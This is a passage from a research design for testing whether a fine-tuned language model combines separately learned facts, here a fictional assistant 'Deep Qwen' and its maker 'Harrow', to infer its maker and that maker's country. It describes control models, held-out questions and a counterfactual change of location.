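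To measure inference, researchers could divide the facts between two kinds of text. Documents would state that Harrow makes Deep Qwen and that Harrow is in Toronto, while conversations would teach the assistant to say "I am Deep Qwen" without mentioning a maker or a country. The model would then have to combine two facts to name its maker and at least three to name its maker's home country. The researchers would also have to check that the documents don't state these answers, because the language model that writes the documents may well infer the answers and include them.

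Two comparison models would help interpret the result. One would be trained only on the conversations, to show how often the name alone leads to the answer "Harrow". The other would be trained on the same conversations and on documents about an unrelated assistant that Harrow makes. If this model also named Harrow, the documents would merely have made the company's name a likely answer to any question about a maker.

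The held-out questions should vary in how similar they are to the training text. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that models trained on political conversations changed their answers less as the questions became less similar to the training data. A renamed model might likewise name Harrow as its maker but still answer "Alibaba Cloud" when asked who should receive a complaint. The model should answer each question both with and without written reasoning, since a model that succeeds only with written reasoning has learned the separate facts but can't yet combine them without writing out the steps.

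The researchers could then repeat the training, changing only Harrow's location from Toronto to Oslo. Neither version would state the assistant's country of origin, so if the model's answer changed from Canada to Norway, it would have to be using what it had learned about Harrow.
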